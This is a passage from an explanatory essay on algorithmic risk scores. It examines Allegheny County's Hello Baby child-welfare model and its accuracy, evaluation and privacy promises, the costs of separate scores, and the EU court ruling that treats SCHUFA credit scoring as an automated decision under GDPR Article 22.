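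The model runs six weeks after a birth, on records the county already holds, and sorts families into three tiers. Parents hear about it in the hospital and can opt out by postcard. The 5% of families with the highest scores are offered the most intensive services. A staff script, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Answers for Parents about the Predictive Risk Model* (2020), describes these services as "completely voluntary". According to Child Welfare Monitor's blog post *Hello Baby*, the county also promised not to share the scores beyond program staff, keep them on file or use them for any child welfare purpose. It would not report a family for refusing help.

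In *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025) used data on 52,520 births, holding back 13,155 of them to test the model. It predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home before the age of three because of maltreatment. In the test, 19.9% of children in the top tier were removed, and these children made up 54.1% of all those removed. The first figure is the precision and the second is the recall, although the paper swaps the two labels.

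About four in five top-tier families would therefore not have lost a child. The researchers think an unneeded offer is unlikely to harm these families, though it may take a place from someone else. An unneeded investigation would be much worse, which is the main argument for not using this score at the hotline.

The model is less good at finding the children in most danger. Children in the top tier were 5.5 times as likely as others to die or nearly die from violence, accidents or maltreatment. But such cases are rare. By the paper's figures, they involved only about 0.8% of the top tier, and about three-quarters of them occurred outside it. Removal is a decision by officials, so a model can predict it well and still miss many of the children removal is meant to protect.

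Nobody has yet shown that the help works. The county has chosen evaluators and plans to publish their results, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby*. Vaithianathan and colleagues call evaluation the next step and say that officials are still designing services for the top tier. They don't report how many families accepted help or whether the county has kept its promise to separate the scores. Two of the four researchers disclose continuing funding for work with the county, so an evaluation by someone else would be especially useful.

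Parents may not believe the promise even if the county keeps it. The same department runs both tools, and TalkPoverty (2019) reported that critics thought Hello Baby would be another way for government to police the poor. A home visitor who sees signs of abuse may also have to report them, whatever happens to the score.

### What splitting costs

Separate scores need separate outcomes to learn from, and the most serious outcomes are usually rare. The Hello Baby data include about 950 removals but only about 93 deaths and near-deaths. The researchers considered physical harm too rare to train a model on, so they used it only to check the finished model. Chance alone makes an estimate of the overall rate uncertain by about 6% with 950 cases and about 20% with 93. Training a model on the 93 cases would target the right harm, but the model might rank families badly. If two actions depend on the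 same outcome, training a model for each wastes data, because omniprediction lets one model serve both.

Separate scores can also contradict each other. When one score has two thresholds, everyone who qualifies for the harsher action also qualifies for the milder one. With two models, a bank could close a customer's account while approving her latest payment. This can be correct if the models predict different events, since someone who runs a scam may still make legitimate payments, such as an electricity bill. If both models predict the same event, at least one is wrong, and staff need a rule for which to follow.

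More scores also mean more to audit. Estimating a risk of 20% to within 4 percentage points takes a sample of about 380 people with that score. Checking three scores in five ethnic groups takes 15 such samples. For Hello Baby, Allegheny County published a methodology report, two ethical reviews and a response to the reviews, in addition to its documents on the hotline tool. Chicago struggled to audit even one score. Its police were already using version 5 when RAND published its evaluation of version 1.

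Splitting a score achieves little if staff see both scores. A hotline worker who notices that a family is in Hello Baby's top tier can't easily forget it, even if a rule forbids using it. Deleting the score after the offer of services, as Allegheny County promised, is a stronger protection than a rule, but it may make it harder for an auditor to check whether the scores were accurate or misused.

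These drawbacks justify choosing the simplest remedy that works, but they are much weaker reasons to keep a shared threshold, because giving each decision its own threshold requires no new model and adds no second score for staff to see.

### When a score is itself a decision

In the European Union, an organization that only produces a score can be legally responsible for a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sends the scores to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman known as OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the weights secret, and said the lenders made the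 decisions.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, rejected that defense in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. SCHUFA's calculation was clearly automated. It also affected people significantly, because lenders drew "strongly" on the score and a German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

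The court also wanted to ensure that someone could be made to explain the score. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, and the lender generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

Producing such a score is therefore forbidden unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by a law that includes safeguards, or based on her explicit consent. She must also be able to give her side, contest the result and get a human to intervene. The court left it to judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, according to the National Law Review.

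The ruling depended on a factual finding about what lenders did (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so the same score might count as a decision in one use and not in another. Suppose a bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores, while a landlord who sees the same scores turns away 30% and bases the rest of his choices on references. By the court's reasoning, the score is probably a decision for the bank and may not be for the landlord. The court gave no percentage at which a score becomes a decision, so a company that sells one score for several purposes needs to know how closely each customer follows it.

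An organization that uses its own score can measure the same thing by counting how often reviewers depart from it. If they almost never do, the review may be a formality, or the score may be good. A better check is whether reviewers change their minds when new evidence contradicts the score. Police work on crime falls under a separate EU law, so the ruling doesn't directly cover Spain's VioGén, where officers rarely changed the automatic grade.

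The rule may soon be loosened. The European Commission wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier, according to a critical paper by AK Europa (2026), a group that represents Austrian workers in Brussels. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments agreed their position on the wider package of GDPR changes in October 2026, and that the EU institutions will negotiate next.
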